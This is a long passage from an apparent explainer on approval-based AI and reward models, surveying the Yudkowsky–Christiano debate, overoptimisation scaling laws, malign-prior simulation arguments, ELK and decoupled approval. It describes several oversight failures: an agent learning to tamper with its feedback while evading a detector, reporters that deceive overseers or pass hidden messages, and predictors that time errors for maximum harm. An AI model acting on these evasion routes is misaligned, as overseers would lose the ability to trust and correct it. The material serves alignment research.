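Different starting assumptions lead to different probabilities. A second AI begins 50% sure that every barrel is red and spreads the remaining 50% evenly over θ. After nine reds, it gives the tenth barrel a 120/121 probability of being red, or more than 99%. A third AI assumes that somebody tossed a fair coin separately for each barrel to decide whether it would be red. The nine reds carry no information about the tenth barrel, so its probability of being red stays at 50%.

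All three AIs follow the rules of probability. The second has the best record but is the most confidently wrong about the tenth barrel. It gave the nine reds a 55% chance in advance, while the first gave them 10% and the third 0.2%.

Many predictors can fit the same observations and still differ on cases nobody has observed. If ten barrels each hold red or white wine, there are 1,024 possible arrangements. Opening nine barrels rules out all but two of these, which differ only on the tenth barrel. Similarly, if there are 20 kinds of case that Hugh has never rated, and he would either approve or reject each kind, more than a million sets of predictions fit his record perfectly. The predictor's prior determines which set it gives.

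A typical reward model has an implicit prior, which comes from the network's design, the text the network learned from earlier, and the training procedure. Developers can change all of these, but they can't determine from Hugh's existing ratings which change would improve the predictions for weddings.

### What the barrels stand for

In Yudkowsky's metaphor, the balls represent parts of a person's values and ways of reasoning that are only partly correlated. Nine ordinary judgements may all depend on the same few parts, while the tenth depends on a part that didn't affect the other nine. The AI can't work out what these parts are from general knowledge of the world alone.

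These are the reflectively consistent degrees of freedom that Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about. Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016) defines them by what a self-modifying AI would want to keep. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill people. An AI that wants only paperclips would refuse to start wanting something else for a similar reason. But an AI that doesn't understand general relativity should lose that defect as it gets better at understanding the world.

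The definition also covers priors. An AI that reasons by updating a prior will want its successors to have the same prior, or an updated version of it. The AI that is 91% sure of red would see no reason to adopt the coin-tossing assumption, because it thinks that assumption ignores good evidence. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two, but looking into the tenth barrel would.

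*Pascal's mugging* is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a defect that might not correct itself. In this thought experiment, a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the price. Suppose Hugh has approved nine small gambles on cheap tickets, all of them good value on average. Two predictors match all nine ratings. The first predicts that he approves whatever has the highest expected payoff, and the second predicts that he approves sensible gambles but ignores absurd promises. A stranger then asks for £50 and promises a trillion pounds in return, and Arthur puts the chance that the stranger is honest at one in a billion. The expected payoff is £1,000, so the first predictor predicts that Hugh would approve the payment, but the real Hugh would refuse.

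The first rule is also simpler, and many prediction methods favour simple explanations. Yudkowsky argues that a concept whose boundaries depend on value judgements may have no simple description, even for an AI that knows a great deal about its surroundings. If he is right, a predictor that favours simplicity may choose a neat rule that fails in unusual cases over the complicated one that Hugh follows.

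Predicting someone else's values is different from having values, though, which supports Christiano. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to give up paperclips. But if a predictor predicts that Hugh will pay the stranger and he refuses, the prediction was wrong by the predictor's own standard, and the predictor can learn from the mistake. For the predictor, Hugh's values are facts about the world, like general relativity. Christiano therefore said that the problem of predicting humans could "almost but not quite" avoid reflectively consistent degrees of freedom. The predictor's prior still affects its predictions about questions Hugh hasn't answered.

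Christiano expected people to correct a wrong prior over time if the agent deferred to them, but that correction depends on the agent recognising which cases are doubtful. An agent that is more than 99% sure of red has less reason to ask about the tenth barrel than one that is 50% sure.

### Predictions that look obviously wrong

A small model illustrates Yudkowsky's worry about a predictor that has the right theory of people and the wrong utilities. Suppose a formula fits Hugh's forty ratings by starting at three stars, adding one for every hour saved and subtracting one for every £50 spent. None of the forty journeys was dangerous, so the ratings contain no information about how many stars to subtract for a risk of death. If Arthur finds a free route that saves two hours but involves walking through a railway tunnel, the formula gives it five stars.

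This is the kind of prediction that Christiano called comically bad. He thought the real issue was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that such a prediction was bad, or at least uncertain, and he didn't think it would be very hard. The formula fails because it uses only forty ratings. A predictor that included even a vague understanding of people would predict that Hugh would object to being killed. Christiano thought his argument required far less than one person's ability to predict another.

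Modern language models fit this description better than the systems of 2015 did. They learn from a lot of writing by people who want to stay alive, so they start with a prior that covers cases missing from Hugh's forty ratings, such as railway tunnels. This helps where Hugh resembles other people, but it helps less with questions that nobody has yet had to answer, such as how much control over a company or an army to give to a machine.

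Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether losing control of one's machines was really much subtler than dying, and so harder for a predictor to recognise as unwelcome. Hugh would certainly object if Arthur told him that a plan would lose him control of his machines. But a real plan might consist of a hundred small delegations, each of which looks like ordinary convenience.

A predictor can flag an instruction without being sure that Hugh would object. Christiano suggested training a classifier to identify instructions to which a person has a 1% chance of objecting vigorously, and he expected it to catch most of the instructions to which people would actually object. In the barrel example, a 1% threshold works for the AI with the uniform prior, which gives white a probability of 9%. It fails for the AI that began half convinced that every barrel was red, which gives white a probability of only 0.8%.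 Whether a low threshold helps therefore depends on how much doubt the predictor's prior leaves.

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor described how a capable predictor might make an error like the tunnel without using such a crude formula. It might predict people's plans by working out what they are aiming at and then planning towards that aim. If it is very good at planning but mediocre at working out aims, it could do well in training and then produce an excellent plan for the wrong aim in a new situation. Taylor wasn't fully convinced by this argument. One reply was that for any predictor with a bad rule there is usually a similar one with a better rule, and training will select the better one once some examples distinguish them. This only helps if those examples come before the case in which the bad rule does harm.

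Carey objected that a rough idea of what Hugh wants may no longer be enough once an agent searches beyond what people ordinarily do. A walk through a tunnel resembles many things people have called dangerous, but a plan that becomes fatal at the twelfth unfamiliar step may resemble nothing anyone has judged.

Christiano accepted part of this. He thought his classifier would work on instructions that a human was predicted to give, but that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to avoid being classified as objectionable. He said such optimisation should never happen. His case is therefore stronger for the pseudo-genie, which predicts what Hugh would say and then does it, than for Arthur, which ranks every available action by predicted approval.

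Yudkowsky agreed that early systems would make errors unlike those of a sophisticated person. He doubted that every fatal act by later systems would involve a prediction error, since a person can approve a plan without seeing that it is fatal. He also took the barrels as a reason to keep consulting real people, since a system could make such a prediction error in some critical new case.

### Simulations and errors in chosen places

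Most wrong predictors are wrong by accident, and there is no reason to expect their errors to fall where they would do the most damage. Christiano set aside one exception when he made his strong claim, a predictor that assigns some probability to being inside a simulation. The simulation could reproduce everything the predictor has observed so far and then differ from reality at a moment chosen by its operators. No past rating is evidence against this hypothesis, because the past ratings would be the same whether or not it were true.

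*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* gives an example about approval. Humanity has built an oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and people ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight and if they give in. Ordinary evidence suggests the President would be happier with a war, because humanity would probably win. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such important moments take few resources to run and may greatly outnumber the real ones, and that whoever runs them probably has values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. The simulators could reward the answer they prefer by showing the oracle a satisfied President after a surrender and a dissatisfied one after a war. The oracle therefore predicts that the President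 will approve of giving in.

The oracle can predict a higher chance of approval for surrender than for war without being nearly certain that it is in the simulation. Say that in reality the President would approve of the war with 80% probability and of surrender with 30% probability, while in the simulation the figures are 0% and 100%. If the oracle assigns a 90% probability to being in the simulation, it predicts an 8% chance of approval for war and 93% for surrender. Its prediction for surrender is higher whenever it assigns the simulation a probability of more than one third.

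The essay gives two explanations for the failure. The first is that the oracle and the people had different evidence about whether they were in a simulation. A farmer who loses his home to the aliens can reasonably doubt that anyone would simulate his whole life just to influence an oracle. The second, more important explanation is that the people asked for a probability when they should have considered how much the decision mattered in each case. A real decision about territory affects far more than one in a simulation that takes little compute. If the real case counts a thousand times as much, war wins by 80 to about 31 in the example above, even with 90% of the weight on the simulation. Weighting cases by importance is harder for an agent that learns what matters by predicting approval, because the weights would have to come from the same predictor.

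Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), credits Christiano with noticing the problem and lists conditions under which he would expect it to occur. The AI has to reason about what causes its observations. It has to think that distant superintelligences care what happens here and are likely to simulate AIs like itself. Its goals also have to depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. An approval predictor could easily meet the last condition. If Arthur's task is to predict the approval of whoever types in the ratings, and Arthur comes to believe that simulators type them, Arthur will predict the simulators' approval.

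The harm in this scenario comes from the AI's own beliefs, so the distant superintelligence might not have to simulate anything. Yudkowsky mainly recommended keeping most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. He also suggested alarms that would go off if they started to.

Christiano's original argument was about the Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. Mark Xu's account of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, points out that a very short program can describe a universe with simple laws. Some of these universes may produce beings with preferences, who would have an incentive to influence anyone using the prior.

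A mathematical guarantee limits how often such a hypothesis can mislead the predictor. Comments beneath *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discuss a version of the method that uses only programs of limited length and running time. Its total error can exceed that of its best program by at most an amount that depends on that program's length. If a correct model of Hugh starts with 1/1,024 of the weight and predicts his replies with certainty, the predictor can assign a probability of one half or less to his actual reply at most ten times.

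Ten mistakes may be acceptable if they are about window seats, but a commenter objected that the guarantee doesn't limit when the errors occur. A program with goals of its own could predict correctly until a false prediction became useful, or make false predictions about options that nobody was likely to choose. If Arthur rejects a journey because of a false prediction, Hugh never rates it, so the error remains.

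The guarantee also applies only to predictions that somebody checks. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, the system answers 100,000 questions a day, a human answers one of them, and the day goes badly if any prediction is unacceptable. If a false hypothesis affected one question a day and the human's question were chosen at random, it would take about 270 years on average for a check to reveal the error. Christiano hoped to do much better by choosing the questions, since a single honest answer in an affected case could eliminate the simulation hypothesis. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* warns that a hostile predictor might exploit this by deliberately disagreeing about a "weird" question that does harm when the human is asked it.

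It is unclear how likely any of this is. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who came to see no obvious logical flaw in the argument. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that the predictor is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and this omission might let strange hypotheses gain weight. But the simulators' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants would need enormous computing power, a strong wish to influence other universes, and perhaps some way of coordinating with rival simulators. Their hypothesis would also lose weight each time an expected intervention failed to happen. The author guesses that the prior isn't malign "in practice", and adds that any predictor people could build would only approximate the prior and might not share its weakness.

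The essay about the oracle also concludes that the problem probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, and that there are more ordinary reasons to distrust such predictions. The simulation is therefore a weak reason to expect current reward models to fail. But the argument still shows that a predictor can have an excellent average record while all of its errors fall in the cases that matter most.

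### Tests on unfamiliar cases

Christiano regarded the question of which parts of human judgement would be hard for machines to learn as empirical. Yudkowsky worried that nobody could settle it before it mattered. If a small model appeared to learn a concept perfectly, he expected to reply that the test problems were the same as the training problems. If the model failed, he expected Christiano to say that a more powerful predictor would do better.

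His first reply applies to much of the research on reward models, including Oprea and Bâra's *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). They trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of comparisons. With text alone, the models stayed below a ROC AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then added four measurements for each answer: its length, a toxicity score, whether it refused the request, and how close it was in meaning to the request. All the models improved, and the best reached 0.84.

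The training and test comparisons came from the same collection, so this improvement shows that the four measurements help to predict those raters' choices. Length could be a useful clue in that collection but mislead a model about people who want short answers. The result doesn't favour either Christiano or Yudkowsky, but another of Oprea and Bâra's findings slightly supports Christiano. They found that safety in context and supportive framing affected the models' predictions more than isolated keywords did. A predictor that relies on context is more likely to work on an unfamiliar request than one that has learned a list of bad words.

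In their review of earlier work, Oprea and Bâra report that combining several reward models, or averaging their internal weights, makes them more robust when the data change but leaves blind spots that a system can exploit. The improvement favours Christiano's position, because it suggests that ordinary engineering can reduce errors in new cases. The remaining blind spots are closer to what Yudkowsky and Carey feared. In the barrel example, if the models have different priors, their disagreement about the tenth barrel is a warning. Ten copies of the AI that is 99% sure of red would give no such warning, because they would all make the same mistake, and this may be one reason why combining models helps only partly.

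Two other recent experiments support Yudkowsky's point that a predictor's good performance on recorded ratings doesn't determine what it will do elsewhere. Wu's reward models were almost equally accurate but ranked some pairs differently, even pairs of a familiar kind. Frick and colleagues found that two predictors with nearly the same fit to votes could differ widely on correctness. Neither experiment involved a catastrophic choice, so they provide little evidence about whether the remaining errors would be comically bad.

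The new studies that Peng and colleagues gave to digital twins are closer to Arthur's situation, because they asked about matters outside each person's record. Adding that record improved accuracy only slightly, which gives Christiano some evidence that general knowledge of people helps a lot in unfamiliar cases. But the twins were poor at telling individuals apart, so they fell well short of Yudkowsky's stricter standard. The vaccine question from the earlier twin study poses more of a problem for Christiano, because the twins' wrong answers looked sensible and a search for comically bad predictions would not have caught them.

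Developers could test the dispute more directly by withholding whole kinds of case from training. They might train a predictor on Hugh's ratings of work trips, hotels and restaurants, then test it on family occasions. If it were right 90% of the time on new work trips and 70% of the time on family occasions, after correction for noise in both sets of ratings, the difference would show how much its accuracy depended on having trained on the same kind of case. They should also count the cases in which the predictor confidently predicted approval and Hugh objected strongly, because average accuracy gives a misjudged window seat the same weight as a missed wedding.

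Such a test can include only kinds of case that somebody has thought of and Hugh has rated. If the predictor passes on nine withheld kinds, the developers are in the same position as the AI after nine red barrels. Their confidence about the tenth kind should depend on how similar they assume the kinds to be, and the nine successes can't fully justify that assumption.

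## What happens when actions are chosen for their predicted approval

Arthur compares many bookings and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. A booking can come out on top because Hugh would love it or because the predictor overrates it. The predictor's error rate on a random sample of cases therefore doesn't measure how often Arthur will act on an error. Arthur can also go wrong when the prediction is right, if Hugh would approve of the booking by mistake. Asking Hugh would expose a wrong prediction but not his own mistake, because he would repeat it in his answer.

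### How picking the top score picks out errors

Suppose the predictor is right about nearly every journey but wrongly gives the top score to 1 in 1,000, all of them bad. An agent that picked journeys at random would book one of these 0.1% of the time. Arthur scores 1,000 candidates before each booking. The chance that none of them has a wrong top score is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If no good journey scores as highly, Arthur therefore books a bad one about 63% of the time.

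The table gives the chance of at least one wrong top score for three error rates, assuming that the errors are independent.

| Candidates compared | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 10,000 | 1 error in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |

To keep the risk constant, the developers have to reduce the error rate as fast as Arthur's list of candidates grows.

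The first of these predictors would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test. On 1,000 random journeys, it would make no errors 37% of the time and usually only one or two otherwise. Researchers use "regret" to mean how much worse an agent does with an imperfect predictor than with a perfect one. Here the test error is about 0.1%, but Arthur makes a bad booking, and so incurs regret, on most of its decisions.

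In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated agent to collect apples in a three-dimensional world. The distance between two blocks in that world set the agent's feedback score, so the agent could change its score by pushing a block. The researchers trained a neural network to detect such tampering, and when they tested it on a separately trained agent, it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained an agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. This agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

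An agent can find a predictor's mistakes without looking for them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs can by itself make a rare error common. It also notes that reducing a complicated judgement to one number isn't necessarily harmful, since a single score can rank the options for a particular task perfectly. The harm occurs when the score contains errors and the search is strong enough to reach them.

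Arthur could lower the risk by choosing at random from the 100 highest-scoring candidates. On average, one of the 1,000 candidates wrongly gets a top score, so Arthur would book a bad journey only about 1% of the time, although it would also usually miss the best journey. Christiano's pseudo-genie avoids most of the problem by having the imagined Hugh do the searching. Christiano accepted that this Hugh would pick the best instructions he could find, but didn't think this put much extra burden on the predictor. Over thousands of decisions the pseudo-genie will still make mistakes, but only about as often as the predictor does.

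### When more search makes the result worse

Many small errors are less dangerous than a few large ones. Suppose that each predicted rating is Hugh's true rating plus an independent error, that both follow a bell curve, and that the errors average zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case, which simplifies to:

expected true rating = average + (predicted rating − average) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

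If Hugh's ratings average 3 stars and vary as much as the prediction errors do, he would give a journey predicted to get 5 stars only 4 on average. Arthur will be disappointed, but that journey is still the best choice, because one predicted to get 4 stars would average only 3.5. With errors like these, a higher predicted rating always means a higher expected true rating, so a wider search still helps.

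Gao and colleagues then tested real reward models and found that past a certain point, a wider search made the results worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. They did this either with best-of-n, which selects whichever of n answers the proxy scored highest, or with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

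As the optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. The gold model is right by definition in this experiment, so the fall could come only from the proxy's prediction errors. Bell-curve errors could not have caused it, so at least some of the errors must have resembled the wrong top scores in Arthur's list.

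They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original language model. For best-of-n, it has an exact value:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0 for a single answer, about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL, the gold score for best-of-n follows:

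R = d(α − βd)

α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. For example, if picking the best of 10 answers gives the highest gold score, then picking the best of about 740 is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

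Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but proxies of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed how far it had moved from the original model when the gold score peaked, which is mildly reassuring about more capable agents. Penalizing movement away from the original model, a common precaution, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

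Some developers skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on the recorded choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these models also get worse with too much optimisation, and that the formula from reinforcement learning fits them well. GPT-4 judged the answers in that study. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

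Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL. If K is smaller than log M, the developers could safely optimise further. If it is larger, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks making the answers worse. The returns to data are small. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

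Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxies, trained on clean labels, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so those results give little basis for choosing between the two formulas. A gain proportional to M accounted for only 57%, so the returns to data diminish quickly. The trend also persisted when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preferences.

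Human votes were not the final standard for any of these curves. The curves also do not show at what point an agent like Arthur would start making worse bookings, because α and β depend on the predictor and the data.

### Whether accuracy forecasts the result

Developers often have to choose between several reward models, and held-out accuracy is the easiest guide to obtain. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how good a guide it is. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each model's scores in turn stood in for human judgment, and the other models served as imperfect predictors of those scores. They then optimised a language model against each predictor and calculated how much of the possible improvement the language model achieved.

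In tests by Wen and colleagues, more accurate predictors generally led to better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. But predictors with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. On mathematical prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-n and about 0.15 for PPO. Accuracy predicted results better when it was tested with more than two answers per prompt. The predictors were all made by adding random errors to the same data, so commercial reward models, which differ in many other ways, may be harder to compare.

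Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a similar contrast among 113 reward models. Each model picked the answer it rated highest out of 16 for questions in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They also used 17 of the reward models to train language models by PPO. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. The researchers conclude that a high score is necessary for good training but not sufficient. However, most of their final tests measured whether answers were correct, which is closer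 to merit than to approval.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training examples from 128,000 answers, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's choices, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results in Chatbot Arena. The best copy scored 1216, against 1178 for the original. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error.

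Accuracy on human votes was the best single predictor of these scores, but it left a lot unexplained. Two of the reward models had almost the same accuracy on hard prompts, 59.1% and 59.3%, but produced copies that scored 1200 and 1172. That 28-point gap is large, since the original was only 50 points behind a version of Llama with almost nine times as many parameters. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the language model can exploit any weak area during training. This would fit the arithmetic of Arthur's list, but nine reward models are too few to establish it.

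Other tests of reward models may better predict how well a language model performs after training. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons for their choices. Accuracy alone was a weak predictor of the language model's performance, but a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with performance on one benchmark. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason will presumably make mistakes when the same reason favors a wrong answer.

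Benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's results even less well when each user wants something different. The correlation between reward models' ranking on *Personalized RewardBench* and their ranking by results was only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalised benchmarks, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide for developers who want to pick the best of a few answers, but a poorer one for a system that is trained heavily to score well with the predictor or that serves one particular person.

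### A correct prediction of a mistaken yes

Suppose Arthur's predictor is perfect. Hugh's sister is getting married in Newport, but there is more than one Newport, and one of the trains goes to the wrong one. Hugh would see a familiar name, a low fare and no changes, and give the journey five stars. Arthur predicts this rating and books the train.

The table of error rates applies to Hugh's mistakes as well as the predictor's. If Hugh would wrongly give the top rating to 1 journey in 1,000, a list of 1,000 candidates has about a 63% chance of containing at least one such journey. A more accurate predictor can lead to a worse choice, because a cruder one might have missed the appeal of that train. Testing the predictor against recorded ratings won't reveal the mistake if the raters share it.

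Yudkowsky described a fatal version of this case to Christiano in their Arbital discussion. He expected an approval-directed design to seek out a proposal that the human would approve even though it would kill them, and to predict that approval correctly. The search would have found "a case where you'd approve something extreme by mistake". He imagined that Christiano would point to a further safeguard, that he would find a problem with it, and so on. He said that a design that did useful things and would kill someone only if it first made a factual error would already solve the problem of friendly AI in principle, but he didn't think Christiano had presented one.

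This case is consistent with Christiano's claims about the pseudo-genie. If Hugh would really order something fatal, the original genie would have obeyed him too, and the weak claim excludes cases where the original genie fails. The strong claim assumes that the human behaves sensibly. But an agent that ranks plans by approval can choose from millions and bring Hugh one that he would like but would never have thought of. Someone who gives sensible instructions may still judge such a plan poorly.

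### The human simulator

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, studied a related problem it called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second model, the reporter, has access to the AI's internal state and answers people's questions about what is happening.

The reporter can give good answers in training in two ways. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's internal state represents about the room. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is safe and the camera works, both answer that the diamond is there. If a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera to show it still on its pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

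The human simulator predicts with complete accuracy what a person would say after watching the video. An approval predictor is supposed to have this kind of accuracy, so its true accuracy can be perfect while the diamond is missing. Christiano's argument about the two boxes relied on an overseer with at least as much evidence as the AI. Here the AI has information about the hacked camera that the person lacks. The designers could aim for the person's considered judgement given that information, but then they need a direct translator to provide it.

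People can't easily train a direct translator, because they would also have to label the cases in which the video deceives them. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways around this. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes, and *ELK prize results* describes the ideas.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being true. Another idea was to detect a human simulator by its resemblance to a model known to predict people, but a scrambled version of the simulator might not resemble that model. A third was to train the reporter to be useful to another AI, which ought to require true information. But the reporter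 could pass this AI a hidden message in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle.

The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that overcame the counterexamples it had listed, then described harder counterexamples to several of the winning ideas. Each counterexample describes a case in which the method fails, but doesn't show that the failure is likely. For one proposal, which compresses the AI's internal state before it is passed to the reporter, the organisation expected real systems to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

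### Answers that only look good

Training can also increase the number of answers that look better than they are. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model for legal reasoning that was rewarded for surface features of its answers. After training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and jargon, but did not state a definite conclusion. On 84 held-out examples, the score rose without a matching gain in correctness. A diagnostic score meant to catch the problem also rose.

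The paper also proves that if a score depends only on surface features and doesn't penalize refusing to commit, a model that never commits gets the best score. Similarly, if Hugh rated travel advice by how thorough it sounded, Arthur could get a high rating for four pages on fares and connections that never recommended a train.

Whether this is a prediction error depends on whose approval the score is meant to predict. If lawyers would recognize the answers as poor, the score predicts their approval badly, and asking more lawyers would correct it. If the jargon would impress them too, the score is accurate, but the lawyers would be wrong to approve. *Better Call Reward* argues that any evaluator, including a human, is vulnerable when relying on such visible signs of quality. But this experiment used a score for surface features in training, so it doesn't show how many people the answers would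 have convinced.

### Letting the present overseer judge the plan

The agent itself would cause some of the worst mistaken approvals. If Arthur, the agent, chooses actions by the rating it expects Hugh to enter later, it has a reason to deceive Hugh or to change what he likes. The version of Arthur that learns only from examples has this problem.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, described a way to avoid this problem in 2018, which Byrnes takes up. The agent can judge each plan by what the present Hugh would think of it. The present Hugh would hate a plan to brainwash him, even though he would be delighted with it once brainwashed, so the plan gets a low score and the agent doesn't carry it out.

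Byrnes argues that something like this already happens in people. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest because he admires someone who values honesty. Alex would love that person's approval, but he doesn't want to win it by a trick, even one sure to work. Although the trick would impress the person later, Alex imagines their disapproval as soon as he thinks of it. Byrnes concludes that a capable mind can work this way, but he admits that other motives may outweigh the imagined disapproval and that he has no plan yet for building an AI on this principle. A reader objected that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good.

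The imagined overseer judges plans while the agent is still thinking, so he could also judge each step of that thinking. Hugh would reject the step "look for a booking that will fool Hugh", so Arthur would never take it. This prevents deliberate deception but not the accidental kind, because an action that Hugh would approve of by mistake can rank highest without any step he would object to. Arthur might compare fares to Newport, which Hugh would approve of, and still rank the train to the wrong Newport highest.

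### Separating the rating from the action

Another way to protect the ratings is to collect them on actions chosen separately from the ones the agent takes. In Uesato and colleagues' method, decoupled approval, the agent chooses one action to take at each step, independently chooses another to ask about, and learns only from the rating of the action it asked about.

Suppose Arthur can either book a train, which Hugh would rate 4, or tamper with Hugh's phone, which Hugh would rate 1. Tampering makes the phone add 4 points to the next rating it sends. If Arthur learns from ratings of what it has just done, booking gets a rating of 4 and tampering gets 1 + 4 = 5, so Arthur learns to tamper. Now suppose Arthur picks an action at random and, separately, picks at random which action to ask Hugh about. It tampers half the time, so half the answers about each action are 4 points too high. The average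 rating is then 6 for booking and 3 for tampering, which is the same 3-point gap as in Hugh's true ratings.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If Arthur could raise only the ratings for tampering, decoupling would no longer prevent tampering from distorting the comparison. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering fall outside their assumption.

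In the world with the apples and the blocks, they compared several ways of training. The table shows the results for one task, with the policy-gradient versions of the two approval methods. (Policy gradients are a family of reinforcement-learning methods.)

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
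| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent whose rewards are secure has nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so the 6% in the last row presumably comes from accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate. With another learning method, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%, so it didn't always bring tampering down to the rate of an agent with secure rewards.

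Most of the improvement came from the change to approval, before decoupling. The agents in the middle two rows are myopic: they choose each action for its immediate approval and give no weight to later feedback. The approver is supposed to consider the long-term consequences instead. Researchers now call this combination MONA, for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. A myopic agent has no incentive to spend ten steps arranging a chance to tamper, because it gets no credit at step one for what happens at step ten. In the experiment, the agent without decoupling tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it didn't seek out the blocks. Uesato and colleagues warn that the benefit probably depends on the task, since a single action may be powerful enough to do immediate harm.

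These methods keep Arthur from tampering with Hugh's ratings, but they don't improve Hugh's judgment. The approver in the experiments was software that had learned the task from the true rewards, and the theory assumes an overseer who understands the situation well enough to judge each action accurately. Hugh doesn't know that the train goes to the wrong Newport, so he would approve of booking it whether or not anyone had interfered with his phone. A myopic Arthur with decoupled approval would therefore still book it.

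Myopia also limits the agent to steps whose value the overseer can see. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that means nothing to its overseer. A learned copy of the overseer can't judge that plan any better. One reader suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the imagined overseer could understand and use to repeat the experiments. This would screen out plans that make no sense and give the overseer some of the knowledge that a direct translator is meant to supply. But the AI would then choose its explanations for their predicted approval too, and the explanation the overseer finds most convincing could still be wrong.

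## Rare objections and the evidence that full coverage needs

A predictor can give the most reasonable answer every time and still lead to an outcome that the overseer would have prevented. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in his reply to Christiano, as an error to expect when a system's predictions cover people only partly. Full coverage means correctly predicting what people would judge in every case the system will meet, including rare and new ones. This is hard to demonstrate by testing, so several researchers have studied systems that ask a person when a prediction is uncertain.

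### One objection in a hundred rounds

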